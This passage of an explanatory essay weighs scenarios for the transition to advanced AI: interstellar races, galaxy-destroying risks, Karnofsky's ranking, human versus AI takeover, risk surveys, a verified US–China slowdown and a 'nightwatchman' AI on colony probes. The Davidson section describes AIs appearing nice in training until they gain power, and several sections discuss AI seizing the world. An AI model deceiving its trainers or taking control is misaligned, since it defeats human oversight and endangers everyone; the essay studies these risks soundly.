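Threats are harder still to copy. Suppose the Locusts announce that they will create millions of suffering digital people unless the Eudaimonians hand over some stars. The Locusts would lose little by carrying out the threat, because they do not care about suffering. The Eudaimonians cannot make an equivalent threat, because the Locusts would not mind if they carried it out. Taylor's argument assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss, which is not true when one side is indifferent to outcomes that are terrible for the other.

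In adversarial technological maturity the AI obeys its controllers, so each side should at least have AI systems willing to compete for it. But if the controllers insisted on understanding and approving every step, a rival that let its AI follow strategies too complicated for any human to check could get ahead.

Mutation could also erode good values during the race. Eudaimonian probes must at some point stop racing and start creating good lives, a change Locust probes never have to make. If a few Eudaimonian probes lost the instruction to stop, they would keep expanding and outnumber the others. Shulman replies that error correction makes harmful mutation far less likely in computers than in animals. With only a few rounds of copying, such mutations would also have little opportunity to occur.

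A commenter on Shulman's post worried that the race itself might involve a lot of suffering. If the software in each probe is conscious, a probe that runs out of energy between stars might feel something like starvation, and most probes in a fierce race would fail. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. He thought that even if their control software suffered as much as possible, the good lives supported by far greater resources afterwards would outweigh that suffering. The commenter partly accepted this and said they had perhaps been too pessimistic.

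### The danger from many independent civilisations

Even if people with good values won a large share of the galaxy, they would still have neighbours. Stone argued earlier that settled star systems would be easy to defend. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) considers dangers that ordinary defences might not stop, such as self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter it touches) and vacuum decay. In vacuum decay, the space we live in would prove only temporarily stable, and a bubble of more stable space would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Stone thinks that without extremely effective governance somebody would almost inevitably cause such a disaster, because the chances add up over time and across many independent civilisations. His follow-up, *Introduction to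 the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, takes its name from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog.

Suppose a billion settled systems each have a one-in-a-million chance of ever destroying the galaxy. If the chances are independent, we would expect a thousand systems to do so, and the probability that none does is about 1 in 10^434. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, each system's chance would have to be less than about one in 100 billion. Few human institutions have been shown to be that reliable, so Stone's conclusion follows easily if the assumptions are right.

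One assumption is that the disaster is physically possible. Whether it is possible is the same for every civilisation, so if there is only a 10 per cent chance that anyone can trigger vacuum decay, the risk from vacuum decay cannot exceed 10 per cent, however many civilisations there are. Considering several kinds of disaster raises the total risk, but not necessarily to near certainty. A commenter on Stone's post objected that most of his examples either depend on doubtful physics or, like self-replicating machines, are things that people could defend against.

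Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in *How stable is our vacuum?* (1983) that cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years at energies beyond those of any particle accelerator, without destroying the part of the universe we can see. This suggests that accelerators like ours are safe, but it offers less reassurance about a civilisation with the energy of a whole star, which might create conditions that have never occurred naturally.

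More ordinary weapons weaken with distance. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who warns about giant lasers in the inner solar system but says they could not strike almost instantly over greater distances. The post replies that a delay may not help if the beam still arrives, and asks whether interstellar "death rays" are feasible.

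The other assumption is that each system's risk is independent. If the colonies all came from one founding civilisation and ran the same carefully tested safeguards, they would probably be safe or unsafe together. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the shared design works perfectly, and a 1 per cent chance that it has a flaw that gives each system a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the disaster. The average chance per system is still one in a million. But the chance that any of the billion systems destroys the galaxy is about 1 per cent, because a disaster can happen only if the shared design is flawed.

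Forethought expects colonies to drift away from their parent civilisations, which would make their risks more independent over time. This drift is less certain if error correction can preserve a colony's goals for millions of years, as *AGI and Lock-in* argues. Independent risks are most plausible after a contest between rival powers, which would send out colonies with different safeguards and no common authority to check them.

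Distance might also contain the damage, because cosmic expansion can put some settlements permanently out of reach. Another commenter on Stone's post notes that in 100 to 150 billion years our own small group of galaxies will be cut off from the rest of the universe. A disaster could then no longer spread between such groups. But gravity holds each galaxy together, so expansion would not protect people who shared one with a reckless civilisation. The same commenter suggested that probes flying in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would also put some settlements permanently out of reach, but speed alone cannot do this, since a bubble expanding at the speed of light eventually catches anything slower.

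Stone's critics have a weaker case when the danger is suffering, because causing it requires no unusual physics. Forethought warns that a cruel or misguided civilisation could create suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. Strong defences would make this harder to stop, since the neighbours could not invade. Retaliation from another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, so Forethought would prefer an AI guardian on every probe.

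A system that triggers vacuum decay could ruin the whole galaxy, but one that tortures its inhabitants ruins only itself unless it also expands. If each system had the same one-in-a-million chance of becoming a place of terrible suffering, about a thousand of the billion would. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might still consider that galaxy very good, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would consider it a catastrophe. The second person would have a reason to oppose unregulated settlement even if the Eudaimonians were certain to win nearly all of the galaxy.

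## Whether it is the second-worst transition

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition could go. From worst to best, they are:

1. misaligned AI
2. adversarial technological maturity
3. negotiation and governance, in which countries agree in advance how to share out the future
4. reflection, in which the world delays every irreversible step until people have decided what they want

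He thinks the first two seem "a lot worse" than the alternatives. But he adds in a footnote that a contest could turn out worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

Karnofsky does not define "worse", but he describes the bad outcomes by what happens to the galaxy, so he presumably means worse for everyone who will ever live. Each type of transition covers many possible futures, so he must be comparing some kind of average. He accepts that some contests would be worse than misaligned AI, so the ranking depends on how likely those contests are and how terrible they would be.

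The averages are hard to compare because misaligned AI is an outcome, while a contest is a situation that could end in a treaty, conquest or an AI escaping human control. To rank the contest as better than misaligned AI, Karnofsky has to assume that people who win power would usually use the galaxy better than a misaligned AI would.

He ranks the transitions by how bad each would be if it happened. How much each should worry us now also depends on how likely it is, so a terrible outcome that almost certainly won't happen may deserve less attention than a milder but probable one.

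### Whether people would rule better than AI

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that it would be worse for a person or small group to seize the world using AI than for an AI to seize it for itself. He calls the essay a rough note and is not very confident in it. His comparison applies most directly to contests that end with a single ruler.

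He begins with today's AI systems. He finds them humble, cooperative and kind, and thinks they live up to human moral standards better than most humans do. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour.

Davidson changed an important word in this argument. In the original version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, from January 2025, he wrote that developers reward AI systems only for "being" nice and helpful, and in the May revision he changed "being" to "appearing". Several people who replied to him on LessWrong thought the difference was crucial, because an AI with quite different goals would also behave well in training if it understood that this was how to get rewards and stay out of trouble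 until it had power. One of them compared the chatbot Claude to an alien that has learned our language and realised that we will kill it if it isn't nice.

Another commenter answered that somebody who plays a kind role in every relevant situation has become kind. That would be a good answer if anyone could test every relevant situation, but nobody can yet test how an AI behaves when it rules the world.

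Experiments with simple games offer a little evidence. A commenter cited one in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cooperated about 65 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people. In another, groups of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate over several generations, while groups running on GPT-4o came to betray each other. The commenter noted that the models had no money at stake. All of these models have also since been replaced, so the results are a poor guide to systems capable of taking over the world.

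Davidson himself has doubts about extrapolating from current systems. He expects developers to train future systems mostly on automated tasks such as programming, where a computer scores the results. This could teach an AI to make steady progress and use resources well, without teaching it to care about anyone. He thinks such an AI might waste much of the future. He still expects it to create a lot of value, because developers would also give it some training in being helpful, harmless and honest.

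### What a takeover reveals

Even if the average AI is nicer than the average person, the AIs that seize power may not be nicer than the people who do. Davidson illustrates this with a graph of two bell curves. For an example with invented numbers, suppose we score values so that higher is better. People average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 2 because we know much less about them. If only those who score below −1 would seize power, that is about 16 per cent of each group. Those people average about −1.5 and those AI systems about −2, so an AI takeover would be worse even though the average AI is better.

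Davidson then argues that this is a misleading way to think about takeovers. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law and accepts human control, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. Developers might give an AI good goals even if they fail to make it accept control. If accepting control and having good goals were completely unrelated, the AI systems that seized power in the example would still average 1.

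He expects people who seize power to be unusually bad and to tend to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But he points out that such people often mistreat others to get ahead, and a ruler who already has everything would have less need to.

People disagreed most about what an AI takeover would reveal about the AI's goals. One commenter thought Davidson was right if AI turns out to be easy to align, but wrong if it is hard, because the AI's goals would then probably be bad whether or not it took over. The same commenter expected training to move towards methods that reward only results, which would make alignment more likely to be hard. Another wrote that the goals of any AI capable of taking over are likely to be close to random, so a takeover would provide little evidence about them.

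Davidson doubts that an AI would care about something completely alien to us, because he thinks people and AI systems divide the world into similar concepts. A critic replied that AI systems often learn goals their trainers did not want. In one well-known case, researchers wanted a system to identify tumours and it learned to identify rulers instead. The system did learn the wrong goal, but a ruler is an ordinary human concept. The critic conceded this and said the goals might become harder to understand as systems became more complex, but knew of no strong evidence for that.

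### Cruelty, competence and distant galaxies

Davidson thinks people are more likely than AI to be cruel for its own sake, out of sadism or revenge. A commenter listed many other human motives for hurting people, including religious dogma, envy and the wish to preserve a hierarchy. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with computers might kill everyone who got in its way, but it would have no obvious reason to keep them alive and torture them. The point about cruelty is probably Davidson's strongest, and it agrees with Karnofsky's footnote.

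He also expects an AI that took over to be more competent than a human ruler, and so less likely to blunder into a disastrous threat or let somebody release a technology that destroys civilisation. But he admits that a person who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. In adversarial technological maturity the winners already have very capable AI that obeys them, so they would be less competent only if they ignored its advice.

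Some commenters on LessWrong discussing *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* defend human rulers on the grounds that they want less. A dictator may have terrible plans for the people nearby but no strong opinion about other galaxies. One commenter therefore expected most of the universe to be pretty good, with the worst places near the dictator. Another objected that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send out probes to gather all the usable energy, leaving nothing for anyone else.

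They also disagreed about extinction. One commenter said that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, because most of what people want apart from food and comfort involves other people, and even a tyrant wants to be loved or feared. A critic replied that conquerors have kept people alive partly because they needed people's help. If AI could provide that help, somebody like Hitler might kill more than 95 per cent of humanity and find AI companions just as satisfying. The first commenter still thought that outcome would be much better than extinction, because the survivors might one day live in a better world.

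None of this directly shows how bad a contest between powers would be. It might end in a settlement, or a large democratic alliance could win outright. Someone who plots to take over the world is likely to be more ruthless than the average citizen of such an alliance. But in a long contest, the more ruthless powers may be the ones that survive.

### How much value an AI takeover would keep

In the discussion under Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, guessed in December 2023 that AI systems that seized power would achieve 10 to 30 per cent of the value that humans would, and that aliens would achieve 50 to 90 per cent. He said he had low confidence in his answers to many of the moral questions involved, and that he could imagine learning things about AI that would make him much more optimistic.

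Matthew Barnett, who started the discussion, suspected that people who think this way are biased towards creatures that evolved. He did not see why the boundary of the human species should matter so much, since human culture and values would change enormously anyway. He would identify more with an AI trained to imitate him than with the human species as a whole. Greenblatt replied that what matters is how the AI would use the resources of the future. He was fairly sympathetic to the idea that a copy of Barnett would use them reasonably well.

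In other comments on the forum, Greenblatt explains why he prefers human control. He expects that after long reflection, thoughtful people would agree more with each other, and with him, than with AI systems whose values came from a flawed training process. People who stayed in control could also later create AI with carefully chosen values. He does not think human selfishness changes the comparison much, because AI systems might be selfish too.

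He also thinks a small number of altruists could do a lot of good through trade. Suppose 10 per cent of people want to use vast amounts of computing power to create good lives, while the other 90 per cent compete for status. The status-seekers might spend their wealth on land on Earth or the best-looking stars, and sell their computing power cheaply to the altruists. This could work if a contest ended in a settlement that left many people with resources of their own, but not under a single ruler, who could keep everything.

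Greenblatt's estimate compares AI takeover with human control, which may itself fall far short of the best possible future, so it must be converted before it can be used to assess Karnofsky's ranking. If humans would on average achieve half of what is possible, AI takeover would achieve only 5 to 15 per cent of it. Humans might also do worse than their average after fighting each other for the galaxy. Greenblatt's figures could therefore support Karnofsky's order or contradict it, depending on how such contests usually end.

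### Malevolent rulers and threats

The ranking is most likely to fail if somebody cruel gains power through a contest. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) study people with strongly elevated dark triad traits or sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, and Hitler had his men film the executions of people who had plotted to kill him.

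Althaus and Baumann suggest that such people may be more common among political, military and business leaders than in the general population, because narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power and may be good at getting it. A cruel ruler with advanced technology might cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, and if he ruled the whole world permanently, nobody would be left to stop him.

Althaus and Baumann are more cautious about how much a leader's personality affects world events. Political instability and extremist ideology may matter more. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook similar signs in leaders who did good. Some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev, used their power fairly well. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as war between great powers,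 "fairly weak".

A contest could cause terrible suffering even if nobody enjoyed inflicting it. A power that threatened to torture digital people, as the Locusts might, could carry out one threat so that its rivals would believe the next. A misaligned AI that had already defeated everyone would have nobody left to threaten, at least until it met another civilisation. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, treats threats and other failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems as possible causes of suffering on an enormous scale.

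Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people would make threats more readily and try less hard to bargain peacefully. AI systems trained to serve them might copy these habits. The evidence comes from studies of criminals and of how people treat their colleagues, so it may be a poor guide to how a head of state would behave with a galaxy at stake.

Malevolent leaders might also make misaligned AI, the worst outcome on Karnofsky's list, more likely. Althaus and Baumann expect such leaders to take more risks and ignore warning signs while developing AI. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors* that working on this problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities.

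People with this much power could do great harm without being malevolent. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* calls this danger "human non-alignment". People who agree on what would be good in today's world might want very different things once they could have almost anything. A winner might sincerely believe that the best use of the galaxy was to fill it with worshippers, while everyone else might think this a disaster.

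### A worked ranking

An example can show how much depends on the worst cases. All of the following numbers are invented. Let the best possible future be worth 1 and an empty galaxy 0, and suppose that misaligned AI is worth 0.2. A contest has four possible endings:

| How the contest ends | Probability | Value | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settlement | 50% | 0.6 | 0.300 |
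| One ruler | 30% | 0.3 | 0.090 |
| Endless competition | 15% | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Deliberate cruelty | 5% | −2 | −0.100 |

The contest is worth 0.305 on average, which is better than misaligned AI, so Karnofsky's order holds. But if deliberate cruelty is worth −10 instead of −2, the average falls to −0.095. The contest is then worse on average than either misaligned AI or an empty galaxy, although 95 per cent of contests still have an outcome worth more than zero.

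The order reverses if cruelty is worth less than −4.1. It could also reverse if cruelty were more likely. If cruelty stayed at −2 and the other three endings kept their relative odds, a 9 per cent chance of cruelty would be just about enough to reverse the order.

Nobody knows how to choose these numbers. A value of −10 for cruelty means that one galaxy of it would cancel out ten galaxies of the best possible life. Some people would find that too pessimistic, and others not nearly pessimistic enough. The probability is just as uncertain, since no one has ever had the power to create cruelty on that scale.

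The example also rates misaligned AI too favourably, because it ignores the chance that an AI would cause extreme suffering. With cruelty valued at −10, misaligned AI would be as bad as the contest if it had about a 3 per cent chance of ending in cruelty and was otherwise worth 0.2. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how much more likely a contest is than misaligned AI to end in cruelty. Davidson's point about sadism suggests that a contest is more likely to end that way, but the size of the difference is unknown.

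Karnofsky's claim that a contest is much worse than negotiation fits the original numbers. If an agreement made in advance is worth 0.6, the same as the settlement in the table, it is about twice as good as the contest. The difference comes entirely from the half of contests that don't end in a settlement. But Karnofsky says that agreements could vary hugely in how good and just they are. A treaty in which a few dictators divided up the galaxy might well be worse than an average contest.

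Given these numbers, it also matters what would replace misaligned AI. One commenter on Davidson's post said that anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average world under human control with the average world under AI control. Comparing the best human future with the worst AI one would not help, because nobody gets to choose between those. Another commenter suggested a narrower comparison, between worlds where developers only just succeed at alignment and worlds where they only just fail. If they only just fail, the AI might keep some human values.

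Making AI obedient is much more valuable if something also stops its owners from fighting. Suppose better alignment research replaces a 10 per cent chance of misaligned AI, worth 0.2, with a 10 per cent chance of the contest in the table, worth 0.305. The expected value of the future rises by 0.1 × (0.305 − 0.2), or about 0.01. If the replacement is instead an agreement worth 0.6, the gain is 0.04, nearly four times as much. If cruelty is worth −10, replacing misaligned AI with the contest lowers the expected value by about 0.03.

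### How the order depends on who matters

Someone who cared only about preventing suffering would rank the transitions differently. On that view, happy lives add nothing, so the settlement in the table would be worth 0 if nobody in it suffered. An AI that killed everyone quickly and filled the galaxy with unconscious machines would also be worth close to 0. The contest would be worth −0.1 because of its 5 per cent chance of cruelty, which would make it worse than misaligned AI.

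Even a peace agreement could rank below misaligned AI for such a person. If the agreement had a 1 per cent chance of protecting a regime as bad as the one in the table, it would be worth −0.02. Most people who worry about suffering also value happiness, so they would not rank the outcomes this way. The reversal also depends on the machines being unconscious. Misaligned AI could again be the worst outcome if it created huge numbers of minds to do its work and they suffered.

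Caring mainly about people now alive changes the ranking for a different reason. These people need very little of the galaxy. Greenblatt thinks a trillionth of the available resources would easily be enough to let everyone live as long as they wanted and keep some form of human civilisation going. So an AI that kept almost everything for itself could still leave everyone alive today very well off. How well things go for them depends on who gets killed or mistreated along the way.

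Greenblatt thinks AI takeover could easily leave humanity alive, because AI systems might give at least a little weight to what existing people want. He thinks human extinction is perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI. But he warns that a violent takeover could kill hundreds of millions of people, possibly billions. A war between rival powers might kill as many.

Suppose, in another invented example, that AI takeover has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise treats people well, while a contest has a 50 per cent chance of causing a war that kills half of humanity. The expected deaths are then 30 per cent of the population for AI takeover and 25 per cent for the contest. A small change in either forecast would reverse this ranking by expected deaths, even if the AI would waste the galaxy and the human winners would fill it with happy people.

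Reflection might also no longer rank first, because people who are already old could die while everyone else was deciding what to do. Greenblatt suggests that people who take a very long view should keep delaying AI until another year of waiting would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. For one version of the view that counts only existing people, he puts the stopping point at about 1 percentage point. That threshold would still justify a delay if AI was dangerous enough, but usually a shorter one. A cure for ageing during the delay would remove much of the conflict.

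### Likelihood and the survey of 2020

Two people could agree with Karnofsky's order and still disagree about what to work on, because they think the outcomes have different probabilities. In the first version of the worked example, misaligned AI loses 0.8 of the best possible future and a contest loses 0.695. Someone who gives misaligned AI a 5 per cent chance and a contest a 20 per cent chance would expect to lose 0.04 to the first and about 0.14 to the second. Someone who gives them 50 per cent and 10 per cent would expect to lose 0.4 and about 0.07.

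People who study these risks disagree widely about how likely they are. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that alignment failures would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5 per cent, and others put it above 95 per cent.

Most early surveys asked only about the total risk from AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post, describes one from 2012 to 2014 by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. People in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20 per cent, while people in ordinary technical AI research put it at about 7 per cent.

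Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked what form a catastrophe would take. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They told the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then asked how likely each of several causes was:

- a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world
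- many AI systems that learn to seek influence, and later take it from humanity
- AI systems that pursue goals that are easy to measure, while people gradually lose influence over the future
- a war between humans that would not have become a catastrophe without AI
- deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war

The median answers for the five named scenarios were similar, at 10 to 12.5 per cent each. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 per cent. When each person's answers for the three scenarios about misaligned AI were added together, the median total was 50 per cent. War and misuse each averaged between 15 and 18 per cent, which suggests a combined total of roughly a third.

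The researchers' estimates varied widely. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and 89 per cent of the researchers gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10 per cent or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answered randomly) to 6 (certain).

The survey does not test Karnofsky's ranking, because its questions were about likelihood and it took place a year before he published the ranking. Its categories also differ from his. "War" would include a nuclear war that AI worsened long before anyone had highly advanced technology, and "misuse" would include an attack by somebody with no serious rivals. A peaceful race that ended with ruthless expanders owning most of the galaxy would probably come under "other". Still, the results suggest that many researchers in 2020 already saw people's use of AI against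 each other as a large part of the danger.

When a reader asked about similar surveys of AI researchers in general, Clarke pointed to a large one from 2016 and its 2022 update. Those covered the overall likelihood of very bad outcomes, but not in detail how they would happen. Another reader tried to use the 2020 results to compare the value of work on alignment and work on cooperation. Clarke warned against this, partly because the same work could reduce several risks at once. He thought some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

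## Dividing resources by agreement, or waiting to decide

Karnofsky ranks two transitions above adversarial technological maturity: a negotiated division of the future, and a period of reflection before anyone does anything irreversible. Both require rivals to hold back when they could lose the most by doing so.

### What the parties would have to agree on

In a brief sketch of a negotiated future on Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that each country, or each person, could create a certain number of digital people in a certain region of space, under rules that protect human rights.

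A limit only on the number of digital people would be easy to get around. A country allowed a million of them could run them a thousand times faster than human brains and get as much work from them as from a billion ordinary people. It could also use AI systems that nobody counts as people. An effective quota would therefore have to limit computing power or energy.

It also matters whether the quotas go to countries or to people. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and a quarter of its output. Equal shares per person would give it 4 per cent of the resources, and equal shares per country would give it about half a per cent, the same as Luxembourg. If its government thought it had a one-in-three chance of taking everything by force, it would refuse the 4 per cent unless it expected the damage it suffered in a war to be equivalent to losing at least 29 per cent of all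 the resources.

This reasoning assumes that a government values the billionth galaxy as much as the first. A government that would be content with a few thousand stars has little reason to risk them in a war, so it may prefer many possible divisions to fighting. Agreement is harder with governments that want as much as they can get.

A division that suits everyone at first may stop suiting a power that grows stronger, because that power can come to expect more from fighting than from keeping the agreement. So the parties have to stop the balance of power from shifting or ensure that cheating would badly hurt the cheater. Either way, they need to know what the other side is doing.

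There is little law to build on, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space but does not set out how to share the energy and materials there. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests settling such matters early, for example by allocating property in advance and restricting weapons, because delaying risky activities might require more international agreement than anyone can achieve. Rivals would probably need to agree before one of them takes the resources. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab unowned resources in the solar system, which would make the lead permanent and leave its rivals little to bargain with.

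### A slowdown that each side can check

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail how two rivals might reach an agreement before either has superintelligence. The project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, previously wrote *AI 2027*. It calls the new scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project wants an international deal between all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

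In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the agreement could work between governments that expect each other to cheat:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, all in America, China or countries that depend on one of the two.
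2. They track down existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records should lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can monitor what the other is running. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet but might take only a year or two to develop.
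4. They set a limit on how capable AI may become and raise it together.

In the mid-2030s they stop advancing AI once it is about as good as the best human experts. Billions of these systems then work on alignment inside secure data centres. If everyone is confident by about 2040 that the AI is aligned, governments give it final control over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make policy. Nobody builds superintelligence until after that handover.

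China might accept an enforced tie because it is behind. America has less to gain from a tie, and the scenario assumes that its president makes wise decisions. In the story, the president acts after several alarming incidents convince the government that it cannot control events while the race continues.

Plan A is also meant to keep the balance of power steady. Alexander notes that if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America's size relative to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. The two countries therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that both monitor. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, adds that each country limits its growth to one doubling a year through tradable permits for computing power. If both grow at the limit, their relative strength stays the same.

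In the same interview, they describe how they would punish a breach. By the time an agreement collapsed, the world might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when it began, so a renewed race would be faster than the one the agreement had stopped. Kokotajlo wants each side to be able to destroy whatever computing power the other has added since the deal. One way is to give the rival a kill switch. Another is for America to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone.

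This would remove much of the benefit of cheating, but it works only if neither side can protect its own machines. A country that secretly disabled the kill switches in its own data centres could shut down its rival's while keeping its own. That kind of first-strike advantage makes war more likely. Destroying computers would also leave intact the robots and factories that each country had built in the meantime.

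Another weakness is that inspectors may miss some chips, which a country could use for a hidden AI project. Plan A requires AI developers to publish their research so that outsiders can see what values they are putting into their systems and whether they are being careful, and a hidden project could use all of that research. Kokotajlo's team thinks such a project could not keep pace with the open ones. But once the open projects stop at the limit, a hidden one could overtake them by reaching the same level and continuing. The team estimates that a country with 1.5 per cent of its chips hidden would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage this way.

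Alexander uses this estimate as one reason not to go too slowly. He also notes that arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide. Plan A therefore provides ten or twenty years, after which something else has to keep the peace. In the scenario, aligned AI with control of the weapons does this.

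The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does happen, but he supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Who would own the galaxies

*AI 2040* deals with space in an epilogue and a supplement. According to Alexander, the team kept this out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange. The plan is to give people in general claims on space resources that they can sell, with universal rights that apply everywhere. The supplement considers making people wait before they sell. It also considers releasing 10 per cent of the resources at once, another 10 per cent after a century, another after a millennium, and so on.

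*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post, objects that rich people would buy up most of the claims, so whoever had money when AGI arrived would permanently own most of the universe. The post compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade.

The epilogue argues in its defence that even the poorest people would be very rich by today's standards. The post replies that the important difference would be in lifespan. A digital person needs energy to keep running, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The post also argues that if people expect their wealth when AGI arrives to decide their share forever, they will grab what they can now and resist any safety measure that slows them down.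 The supplement recognises a similar danger, that people who expect a division based on bargaining power will spend the crucial years improving their position.

The post proposes two remedies. One is to ban people from selling their shares, much as many countries ban the sale of organs. The other is to allocate only the space within 1,000 light years now, and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process. That would leave more than 99.9 per cent of the galaxy's stars unallocated for now.

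A ban on sales would prevent some good trades as well as bad ones. Greenblatt's altruists, for example, could no longer buy computing power cheaply from people who mainly wanted status. Waiting to divide most of space leaves more options for later, but one commenter pointed out that people could gain extra shares in later rounds by copying themselves. The post's author replied that the rules could treat all copies of a person as one claimant. Another commenter expected redistribution to become more popular after superintelligence, because people could no longer defend inequality as a reward for hard work.

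Some people doubt that any of these claims would be worth having. *On owning galaxies*, another LessWrong post, argues that people who plan to exchange AI shares for galaxies lack imagination, since humanity's survival is much less certain than they suppose. A commenter replied that AI might stay aligned in roughly the way it is now, by following its developer's written specification, and that property could then survive. If rival powers had obedient AI, a claim to a galaxy would have value only to the extent that the strongest powers were willing to enforce it.

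That makes it hard for a division to be both fair and stable. The powers that could win a war are the ones whose consent matters most, and they will not sign a treaty that ignores their strength. They might still accept equal shares for everyone if they were satisfied with a small part of the universe, were very afraid of war, or did not yet know who would be strongest. This last possibility is a good reason to negotiate early.

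### A guardian on every probe

A treaty signed on Earth would be hard to enforce in another galaxy. If someone there seized a neighbour's stars, the news might take millions of years to reach anyone who could respond, and people in other galaxies might prefer not to intervene. Forethought cites an observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months.

In August 2026, Forethought developed an idea that the *AI 2040* supplement mentions in passing, which is to send the enforcement along with the settlers. It calls the enforcer a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The nightwatchman would be a superintelligent AI, and the plan runs roughly as follows:

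1. People delay interstellar travel until they have thought carefully about the nightwatchman's design and rules. They might also wait until technology is close to its limits, so that they know which dangers it has to prevent.
2. Every probe that leaves the solar system has to carry a nightwatchman. Slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves could be exempt.
3. In each new colony, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage. It watches the growth of industry and makes sure that any new superintelligent AI either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
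4. It lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself, and it stops any launch that breaks the rules against wasteful racing.
5. It checks how the colonists use computers and other resources, and prevents them from seizing other people's property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or destroying the universe.

The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts if people wanted it to. Without enforcement, somebody on Earth might keep a bargain with a partner in the Andromeda galaxy for two million years before learning that the partner had cheated. The nightwatchman might also collect taxes for scientific research or defence against aliens. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else.

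The rules could change after the probes had left. If everyone voted to ban something new, each nightwatchman would add the ban to its list. If somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe, the nightwatchmen would all be updated to detect it, though Forethought expects people to have found most such dangers before leaving the solar system. Updates would be slow, because a proposal from the centre of our galaxy would take about 50,000 years to reach the edge, the votes would take as long to come back, and the result would take as long again to go out. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages.

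Forethought concedes that this would lock in whatever rules people chose. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, but if they were too narrow or too easy to change, somebody would get around them or rewrite them. Forethought thinks its version might be close to the least lock-in that could still prevent a catastrophe.

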